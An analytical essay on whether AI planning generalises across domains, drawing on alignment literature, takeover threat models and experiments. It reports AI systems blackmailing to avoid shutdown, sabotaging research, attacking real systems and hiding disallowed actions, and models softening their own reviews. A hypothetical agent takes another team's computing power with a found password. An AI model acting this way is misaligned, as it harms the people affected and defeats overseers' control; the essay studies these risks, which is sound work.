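A model can have a skill and use it only in some situations. If planning works this way, a system could pursue an outcome very effectively when writing software but make no plans when telling a joke or answering its supervisors. But if planning is a single ability, a system that plans very well in one domain can plan in all of them, including how to get around its developers' restrictions.

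### The case for a single ability

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis treats general intelligence and goal pursuit as two descriptions of the same algorithm. On this view, every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, so the algorithm needs a goal, though not a fixed one, just as a route planner needs a destination but accepts any address. Ruthenis combines this with the argument that general intelligence works in every domain, and concludes that nobody can build "a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer".

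Ruthenis expects that developers won't be able to stop a general reasoner from deceiving by finding and suppressing the parts that produce deception, because a system that can invent new ways of thinking can rebuild deception from other parts. A system without that ability is no longer general, and Ruthenis thinks it won't produce original research either.

This argument is about the ability to scheme, which is different from the motive to do so. A locksmith has most of a burglar's skills, but few locksmiths burgle houses. Ruthenis accepts this distinction and thinks the only hope is to build a system that could scheme but whose goals give it no reason to.

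Yudkowsky's version, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised in a written discussion in 2021, starts from what hard problems require. A plan that changes the world a great deal has to work despite surprises, so the planner must forecast what could happen, notice obstacles and look for ways round them. Long lists of shallow heuristics probably can't do this. Developers keep selecting systems that succeed at harder tasks, so they will eventually select ones that use this kind of consequentialist reasoning, but the selection doesn't determine which goals the reasoning serves.

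Ngo suggested building systems that only describe plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would help very little, because people probably wouldn't understand all of a plan powerful enough to matter and could cause a disaster by following it. According to Shah, Yudkowsky accepted that a consequentialist system with built-in constraints is possible, but expected it to be hard to build because constraints tend to weaken the reasoning.

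Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argues that consequentialism comes from the methods developers use. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning (choosing actions by simulating their results) both work by finding whatever leads to a good score. Byrnes argues that systems built this way naturally become ruthless, even if they make plenty of mistakes. By ruthless, he means that they respect people and social norms only when doing so serves their goals.

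Byrnes accepts that a planner can be narrow. AlphaGo Zero, for example, can plan how to win at Go but can't reason about blackmail. He doesn't find this reassuring, because people will eventually build systems that can run a company for years or invent a scientific paradigm. He thinks the human brain also runs on reinforcement learning and planning, and that most people aren't ruthless because evolution gave them an unusual reward function. Nobody has yet invented an equivalent for AI, and a learning algorithm won't discover one by itself, because it starts with its reward function.

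How well this describes language models depends on whether their behaviour comes more from reinforcement learning or from imitating human text. A model that mostly imitates people may have learned some of their scruples as well as their skills.

### The case for many habits

Matt, one of the two participants in the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, distinguishes a system that pursues one fixed goal everywhere from one that can pursue goals capably but has different goals in different contexts. Matt thinks a highly capable system only needs to be the second kind.

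A system running a six-month machine learning research project has to choose an objective, break it into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. Matt argues that it could do all this with learned habits that work well together. These habits would produce consequentialist behaviour within the project, but the system would never search through everything it knows for ways to reach its goal. The same system might look many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect on anybody.

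Matt also distinguishes what a system knows from what it uses when planning. A model could understand exactly how to break into a server and still never consider doing so when it needs one. A system can also get better at reaching outcomes without searching more. If two chess programs run the same search but one has learned to evaluate positions better, that one will look much more goal-directed.

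Matt's co-author replied that research constantly requires noticing that some knowledge is missing, acquiring it and using it in the plan. A system that can do original research must have practised this pattern in thousands of different situations, so it would tend to extend its planning into any area that contained something useful, including areas it knew about but hadn't yet planned with. If the pattern were too narrow to extend planning in this way, it would probably also be too narrow for research.

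Matt answered that a model's access to its own knowledge can be oddly uneven. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The co-author agreed that recall is uneven but thought the procedure for seeking knowledge would still be general, just as someone who can't recite the alphabet backwards can work it out with a pencil.

I think the most important disagreement in the dialogue is about whether a habit survives when it gets in the way.

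Suppose training has given a research model a strong preference for one scientist's style. Matt expects the model to keep overlooking good strategies that don't fit that style. The co-author expects that after months of failure, the model will notice which kinds of ideas it never has and practise having them. The model would correct a habit this way, but it would have no reason to correct a goal. A habit of leaving other people's servers alone might therefore disappear too.

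One reader suggested training systems to review their tactics but never their overall aims. Another participant doubted that such a system could be very useful, because hard problems sometimes force people to rethink their whole strategy.

Shah agrees with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects require consequentialist reasoning. But he expects heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amount to such reasoning, whereas he takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, researchers should have a long period in which to study systems that plan well in some domains and badly in others. The models of late 2026 fit this expectation. Fable 5.2 could plan a business and then, when asked for polish, write an 87,000-word rulebook. Ruthenis could still reply that such a model hasn't yet grown into its general intelligence.

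### A coding agent without enough computing power

Suppose a coding agent has practised on millions of failing tests. It reads the error message, finds the missing file or faulty line, fixes it and runs the test again. Then the tests fail because they need more computing power than the agent has. In an old log file, the agent comes across a password for another team's graphics processors, an opportunity unlike any in its training.

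If planning is a single ability, the agent treats the shortage as one more obstacle to a passing test. It looks for a way to remove the obstacle, finds that the password would work, and uses it unless another of its goals rules this out.

If planning is a set of habits, the agent does what it has learned to do about slow tests. It makes the code faster, tries a smaller dataset or reports the problem. It could explain what the password is for if asked, but it doesn't consider using the password.

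The co-author makes a good point about a similar case in the dialogue. A truly original six-month project would contain more than ten steps that are less like the training data than taking the processors is, so an agent that can manage those steps should also manage to take the processors. Matt had no refutation, but neither of them could define "less like", and what matters is how similar the situations are for the model. Cheng and colleagues' theory of transfer depends on the same unknown similarity.

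Even if the agent hardly ever thinks of the password, further training could turn the idea into a habit. Suppose it takes such shortcuts in 1% of attempts, and that they succeed 90% of the time while honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. If each round of training teaches the agent to imitate its own successes, the odds of a shortcut triple every round:

1:99 → 3:99 → 9:99 → 27:99 → 81:99 → 243:99

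After five rounds, the agent takes a shortcut in 71% of attempts. Developers can score any shortcut they detect as a failure, but if they detect only half, the odds of a shortcut still grow by 50% each round. The odds fall only if developers detect more than two-thirds of the shortcuts.

Real AI systems have sometimes gone well outside their tasks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. This is evidence against expecting planning to stay reliably within the assigned task. It doesn't settle whether planning is a single ability, because a model that had practised hacking in exercises could attack real targets out of habit.

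### Consistent errors and random errors

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' errors are. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the *incoherence*:

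incoherence = variance / error

Suppose an agent's code passes a test in 60% of attempts, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total error is 0.40, and the incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. An agent that failed every time would have an incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software. They used a related calculation, based on probabilities, for multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

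On every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, although this last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

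Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. With eight answers, a variance of 0.24 falls to 0.03. If bias² stays at 0.16, incoherence drops from 60% to 16%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't send eight versions of an email and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

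That is a reasonable reading of their data, but incoherence is a poor measure of whether a system is scheming. With a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the success rate. An agent that behaved well in 95% of attempts and carried out a well-planned theft in the other 5% would score 0.95, or almost completely incoherent.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers don't believe that training had rewarded the wrong thing on them. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models get better at doing what training rewards. The coding agent with the password, for example, would make fewer mistakes but take its shortcuts more consistently.

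The models date from the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have since completed long pieces of work. Variance tends to build up over a task unless something corrects it. If each of 100 steps goes right 99% of the time, the task succeeds 37% of the time. If a check catches nine out of ten errors and the model repairs them, the success rate rises to 90%. Lean can provide such a check for a proof, but nothing comparable exists for running a company. A system might therefore pursue a goal steadily through a very long proof but drift from it in a much shorter business project, even if it uses the same planning ability for both.

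### Do good values transfer as far as skill?

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans have and chimpanzees haven't. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the systems' alignment will fail to generalise along with their abilities. In a later post, he added that the turn will probably break many of the good properties a system already had.

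One reason to expect this is that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will see a bridge fall down, but one who wants the wrong thing can build good bridges for years without meeting any evidence of a mistake. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument.

Ruthenis suggests that training might give a system a heuristic that rejects plans that harm people but recognises harm only in certain forms. When the system developed new ways of thinking, the heuristic might not respond to them. The system might also decide to remove the heuristic, as a person can use exposure therapy to get rid of a phobia.

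Others have argued that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. Recognising a cruel act is often easier than carrying out a complicated plan, so a system might be able to judge actions in domains where it can't yet do much. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

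*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that good conduct can transfer. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where they could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Kutasov and colleagues think this was mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model acting by itself with software tools fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, perhaps including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

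They tried several kinds of further training on Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 22% |
| **Behaving well in similar dilemmas** | 30 million | 15% |
| **The same, with ethical reasons explained** | About 30 million | About 3% |
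| **A larger set with reasons explained** | About 85 million | About 1% |
| **Advising users who face ethical dilemmas** | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the model was trained only on chats in which it advised a user who faced a dilemma, and it had no tools to act with. Yet this training reduced misbehaviour as much as the best direct training did, a transfer ratio of about 1, using a twenty-eighth of the text. By comparison, mathematics training gave Llama a ratio of at most 0.17 on open-ended requests.

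The explanations seem to have been essential. In the last stage of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Judging it by a low score on the original test would have overstated how well it behaved elsewhere.

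Another possible explanation is that a model became better at noticing that a dramatic scenario was probably a test. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Training models on documents about AI behavior has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with smaller models, the benefits survived later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about good or bad AI made no substantial difference to one model in realistic chat and agent tests. The experiments used different models and documents, so it is unclear which difference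 matters.

The documents a model is trained on can also change what it later learns from examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended values they had been trained on beforehand. Examples of good behaviour are usually compatible with several principles, and the documents seem to affect which one the model learns.

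Developers can check how far a fix transfers when they can measure the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked in longer conversations, on models up to 4.7 times larger and on a benchmark Claude hadn't used. All ten problems already had public tests, so the result doesn't show that anyone could fix a failure that is hard to recognise.

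Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice training, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and most of the simpler ones worked much less well.

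Bad tendencies can transfer too. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes models that ask other copies to review their work but word the instructions so that the review is more lenient. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that the models learned to play down problems in their own reports and carried the tendency over to writing these instructions.

None of these experiments tests the sharp left turn, because none involves a system whose abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training. Going from giving advice to acting in a fictional office is a much smaller change than the one Soares has in mind. Developers could look for early signs by testing each new model in less and less familiar situations and recording whether it stops behaving well while it is still competent. A coding agent that could operate any server, but respected other teams' passwords only on the kinds of server it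 had trained on, would be a small example of what Soares predicted.

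## What could a system with uneven abilities achieve?

A consequentialist system that is superhuman in only a few domains could still have a very large effect on the world, if they were the right domains. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines *advanced capabilities* in a way that allows for this. An AI system has them if it outperforms every human at certain tasks that bring a lot of power in the modern world when done extremely well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

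A system doesn't have to be good at all of these. AlphaGo Zero doesn't qualify because beating everyone at Go brings very little power, but a system that could replace the best engineers would qualify even if it couldn't tell a joke. It could also consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as they automate the task almost completely. The models that proved famous theorems in 2026 probably don't meet that condition, at least based on those proofs alone, because people still chose the problems.

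Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. Carlsmith also doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger, partly because the tasks that bring power change with technology. Skill at navigating by the stars, for example, mattered far more in 1500 than it does now.

The definition is part of an argument about whether AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. The argument also requires the system to make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Finally, the system must have *strategic awareness*, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings. AlphaGo plans, but its model contains only the Go board. A system could likewise be the best chemist in the world without ever considering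 what it could do with more computing power.

### A plan with one weak step

Suppose that a system is superhuman at chemistry but bad at dealing with people, and that its goal is to bring a new drug to market. It has to find a compound that works, find a way to manufacture it, and persuade a hospital to run the trials. It has a 0.99 chance of success at each of the first two steps and a 0.3 chance at the third. (A real drug involves many more steps and much worse odds.) If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

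0.99 × 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29

Perfect chemistry and manufacturing would raise this only to 0.30. A modest improvement in persuasion, from 0.3 to 0.4, would raise it to 0.39.

More skill at the strong steps hardly helps here because there are only two of them. Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 discussion, pointed out that a lower error rate per step could have a disproportionate effect on long chains of reasoning, for example in engineering or management. If the chemistry took 200 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed only 4% of the time. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% would raise that to 25%. But more skill at chemistry can't raise it above 30% unless the weak step also improves.

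The system could pay someone else to do the weak step. If an agency that arranges trials for a living succeeds 80% of the time, hiring it raises the chance for the original three-step plan to

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.78

This works only if somebody sells the service, the system can afford it, and the system can tell a good agency from a bad one. A system that is bad at judging people may struggle to do that. If half of the agencies succeed 80% of the time and the other half 10%, a system that picks one at random has a 45% chance of success. The agency also has to agree to do the work, so it can ask what the plan is for. That hardly matters for a useful drug, but it could stop a plan that people would object to.

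The system could also keep trying. If it asks five hospitals, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The whole plan then succeeds about 82% of the time, slightly more often than with the agency, although the system is no better at persuasion than before.

Repeated attempts help when each one takes little time and money, the system can recognise success, and a failure doesn't spoil the next attempt. Asking hospitals meets these conditions, but running the trial doesn't, because a trial can take years and a drug that seriously injures the first patients may never get another. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system's proposal has a flaw every hospital would notice, and that each hospital otherwise has an independent 60% chance of agreeing. A single request still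 succeeds 30% of the time, but at least one of five succeeds only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49%, of the time.

A system that chooses its own plans may be able to avoid the step it is weak at. For example, if its goal is to make money from chemistry, it could sell the compound to a company that already runs trials. A weakness is therefore most limiting when every plan for reaching the goal requires the weak ability, nobody will help, and a failed attempt has serious consequences.

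### Is long-term strategy a weak step?

Weakness in long-term strategy might be hard to avoid. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI will have its greatest advantage on tasks whose results people can evaluate on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They expect a much smaller advantage, if any, in setting a company's strategy for the next decade.

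Their main reason is that the distant future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Making the initial measurements twice as accurate then gives only one more day of useful forecasts, and making them a thousand times as accurate gives about ten. Far enough ahead, even a very sophisticated forecaster can do no better than someone who knows the average weather for the time of year. Barak and Edelman think a company's future depends on so many people's decisions that it is unpredictable in much the same way.

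Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive test scores that the army collected from Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They reason that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

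This is weak evidence about AI. Boards also look for other qualities, such as experience and charm, and few candidates have all of them. In the same data, chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, less than half the margin for those who ran the largest companies. Ability may therefore matter for leadership, although people who run large companies could differ in other ways.

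Another obstacle is that long tasks are hard to train on when the reward comes only at the end. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts at a 10-step task reach the end, but only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task do, so the system gets very little information from each attempt at the longer task. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which isn't possible when running a company.

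Barak and Edelman don't rule out a long-term AI planner, but they think it would really be competing with people who have their own AI engineers and advisers, and wouldn't have an overwhelming advantage over them. A human chief executive could ask an AI adviser to simulate the effects of selling a product at a loss, then check whether market share grew. An AI chief executive might have a plan that no human could follow, like a queen sacrifice that makes sense only after examining thousands of replies. The board would have to trust the plan for years without being able to see whether it was working.

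Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- Weather doesn't accumulate, but money and technology do. An investor can plan to save for thirty years without predicting any particular year, and economies have grown for centuries despite being hard to forecast.
- A system doesn't need an advantage in long-term strategy in general. One plan that people can't match would be enough.
- A system that is bad at long plans can make short ones. If it is a superb engineer, it will look for a goal that it can reach mostly by engineering.
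- Scientists also have long-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and it was far from obvious at first that the outline would work.

The objection about money seems the strongest. If a good strategy mostly means gathering resources and keeping options open, a system can follow it without detailed forecasts. But people can follow the same strategy, so an AI system has an advantage only if it is better at gathering resources than they are.

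The example from mathematics suggests that Barak and Edelman's distinction combines two things, how long a task takes and how long it takes to find out whether the work is going well. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a very long task that ran to millions of lines, but a program could check each one. Progress on tasks like this is weak evidence about a ten-year strategy that nobody can evaluate until the tenth year.

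Barak and Edelman hope that developers can get most of the benefits of AI from systems that have only short-term goals. A critic replied that training on short tasks might not keep the goals short-term. Suppose that a coding system sometimes hides its bugs, and that its developers find them weeks later and penalise it. This training favours systems that don't hide bugs, but also systems that think further ahead and hide bugs well enough that nobody finds them. How serious this would become depends partly on who is harmed by the hidden bugs. A company has a strong reason to solve the problem properly if the bugs lose it customers, but not if the harm falls on its customers or neighbours instead.

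### The Riemann hypothesis and nanomachinery

In a 2021 comment in his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky made a prediction about uneven abilities. He was relaxed about AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, but much less relaxed about an AI that could design nanomachinery (machines the size of molecules), using proteins to build the first factories. He called the two "legitimately different orders of problem" and thought only nanomachinery could lead to "pivotal impact".

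The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirms that a system can prove it while still having obvious weaknesses elsewhere, and the proof by itself gives nobody much power. The proof doesn't show how much harder it is to design nanomachinery, because no AI system has designed any. Unlike a proof, a molecular machine has to work in a real liquid at a real temperature, so its designer probably needs experiments as well as calculation.

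The proof was also a joint effort, so it is not a pure example of what a model can do alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge describes having the idea of combining two quite different approaches that had worked in a simplified setting, and guiding Claude to the right version of the full problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. Like the agency in the drug example, Alpöge supplied a step at which the system might have been weak. Claude might have found the same approach without help, but we can't know that from this proof.

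Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's reaction, which was more alarmed than the 2021 comment. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the result to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade, but the same process may be able to enrich it further.

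The two comments are compatible, since a theorem can be harmless even if the method that produced it isn't. But the things people can "definitely test" differ greatly in how long each test takes. A program can test a proof in hours and a small change to a learning algorithm in perhaps a day. People could test a molecular machine by building it and seeing whether it works, but each test might take months of laboratory work. If the methods depend on millions of quick tests, they will work for AI research long before they work for nanomachinery.

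Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes seriously the possibility that the skill won't spread much beyond mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Williams also describes how badly people had predicted the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, including this one, by the end of the year. We should be no more confident in forecasts of when AI will be able to design nanomachinery.

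Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that these abilities arrived in a lucky order. AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the world, so people may be able to use it to solve alignment first. Snider adds that Claude is reliable enough to work unsupervised on a person's computer for weeks, and that it worked on the Riemann hypothesis instead of giving up or hacking into a university to look for someone else's solution.

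One commenter asked how weeks of unsupervised research differ from acting independently. Another objected that a model this good at mathematics and code would certainly help make AI more capable, but might still be very far from solving alignment, if alignment has a solution at all. This objection is serious because capability gains can be measured, while it is often unclear whether a piece of alignment research has succeeded, so an uneven system could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Claude's good behaviour is also only one case, and other runs of Claude have attacked real systems.

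### Keeping a system ignorant of people

If a mixture of strengths and weaknesses can be safer than general ability, developers could try to create one deliberately. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described such a proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else.

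A system that knows almost nothing about people would be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger also suggests that learning to model people, who pursue goals, makes a system more likely to start pursuing goals itself. STEM AI might still find cures for major diseases, and Hubinger thinks the economic gains from science alone could exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI.

In the drug example, this means setting the system's chance of success at the persuasion step close to zero and leaving that step to people. The people who persuade the hospital can also decide whether the drug is worth testing. To decide well, they must understand what the system has designed, and a system without a model of its readers would explain it poorly.

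Hubinger argues that a sufficiently capable STEM AI would probably still have reasons to come into conflict with people, because resources help with almost any goal, including scientific ones. Restricting its thinking to science may also not be enough, since it could create another model that thinks about other things. Developers would have to prevent the system from running searches of its own, or ensure that any such search considered only the immediate task, and Hubinger is unsure which would be better.

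STEM AI also couldn't help with alignment research, the work that many safety researchers most want from AI, because the case for its safety depends on its never thinking about people or about how to align AI with them. Every other proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* could help with that research. STEM AI could even make the situation worse by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no safer.

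It is also unclear where to draw the line between scientific knowledge and knowledge of people. A system could probably design an antibiotic without knowing what patients believe or want, but an antidepressant has to change how people feel. The leading models have moved away from a STEM AI since 2020, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they practise any mathematics. A developer who wanted to build a STEM AI today would have to give up most of that text or somehow remove what the model had learned from it about people.

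Even a perfect filter on the training data might not limit what the system could learn later. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed AI systems that only answer questions, Yudkowsky asked what restricted set of questions could be useful enough to save the world without producing dangerously general machinery inside the system. If general reasoning is a single ability, a STEM AI would have that machinery and lack only facts about people, which it might pick up quickly from a few conversations. If reasoning consists of many separate habits, its ignorance of people would last longer.

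### Could AI research close the other gaps?

A system could be weak in many domains but very good at AI research, and that skill might be enough to remove its weaknesses. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects so much progress to follow in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

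The argument starts from how quickly AI improved at well-defined mathematical problems. Patel accepts Ord's point that there is little evidence that models can ask powerful questions, but notes that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, so settling thousands of random conjectures would have limited value for them. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, so trying thousands of small ideas would be very valuable even if nobody understood why the good ones worked.

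Patel also cites signs that AI already speeds up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. TasteVal supports the same idea, since models in it needed less computing than human experts to reach the same result.

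In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he argues that progress in one field could still help with weddings or essays, because improvements in how models learn tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing text and images too. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between those two models.

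Patel discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that turning fuzzy concepts into a measure that a model can't exploit is most of the work of building general AI. Automated researchers can improve any score, but someone has to find a score that measures good video editing. Patel replies that researchers already have general measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A more ambitious measure would be whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

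Patel's reply is convincing for the ability to learn, which these measures test, but less convincing for taste. A model that learns ten times faster might become a good film editor after watching an editor work for a week, because the editor's choices would supply the missing information. It would still need that week and somebody whose judgement was worth copying, since better learning doesn't create a standard for what makes a film good.

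Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower process, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) records his discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep making AI research more efficient with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, and each improvement speeds up the next through many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives about a 10–20% chance that this happens in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

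A simple model shows why they can look at the same evidence and disagree so much. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes six months, and that each doubling makes research twice as fast but also makes the next doubling harder to find. The time for each doubling is then the time for the previous one multiplied by

*k* = (how much harder the next doubling is) / 2

If each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the one before, *k* is 0.75. The doublings take 6 months, 4.5 months, 3.4 months and so on, and the first five take about 18 months in total. If each is three times as hard, *k* is 1.5, and the first five take more than six and a half years. Nobody has measured *k* well enough to rule out either case, and *k* probably changes as researchers use up the easy ideas.

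Fixed computing power makes it less likely that research would become twice as fast with each doubling. If half of a project's time goes on running experiments, researchers who think infinitely fast can finish it only twice as quickly. AI researchers could get past this limit by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but some ideas work only at large scale.

Erdil's longer timeline still includes rapid progress. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects that weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly afterwards.

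Even if Kokotajlo is right, the gaps may close at different speeds. Better learning methods could help almost at once where a model learns inefficiently from the examples it has, but where it lacks examples, somebody has to collect them. In the earlier calculation, it took 3,200 launches to tell a slightly better way of launching products from a slightly worse one. A cleverer system could reduce that number, but it would still have to wait for the sales results.

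In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this matters. Ngo thought it would take a long time to train AI on open-ended goals in the real world, because long-term feedback is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that building environments would slow progress much, since it is usually easier to set a hard problem than to solve it. This is true of games and mathematics, where whoever sets the problem also sets the rules. But a simulated patient is useful for testing drugs only if it responds as real patients do, and researchers have to follow real patients for five years to find out whether a drug is still safe after that time.
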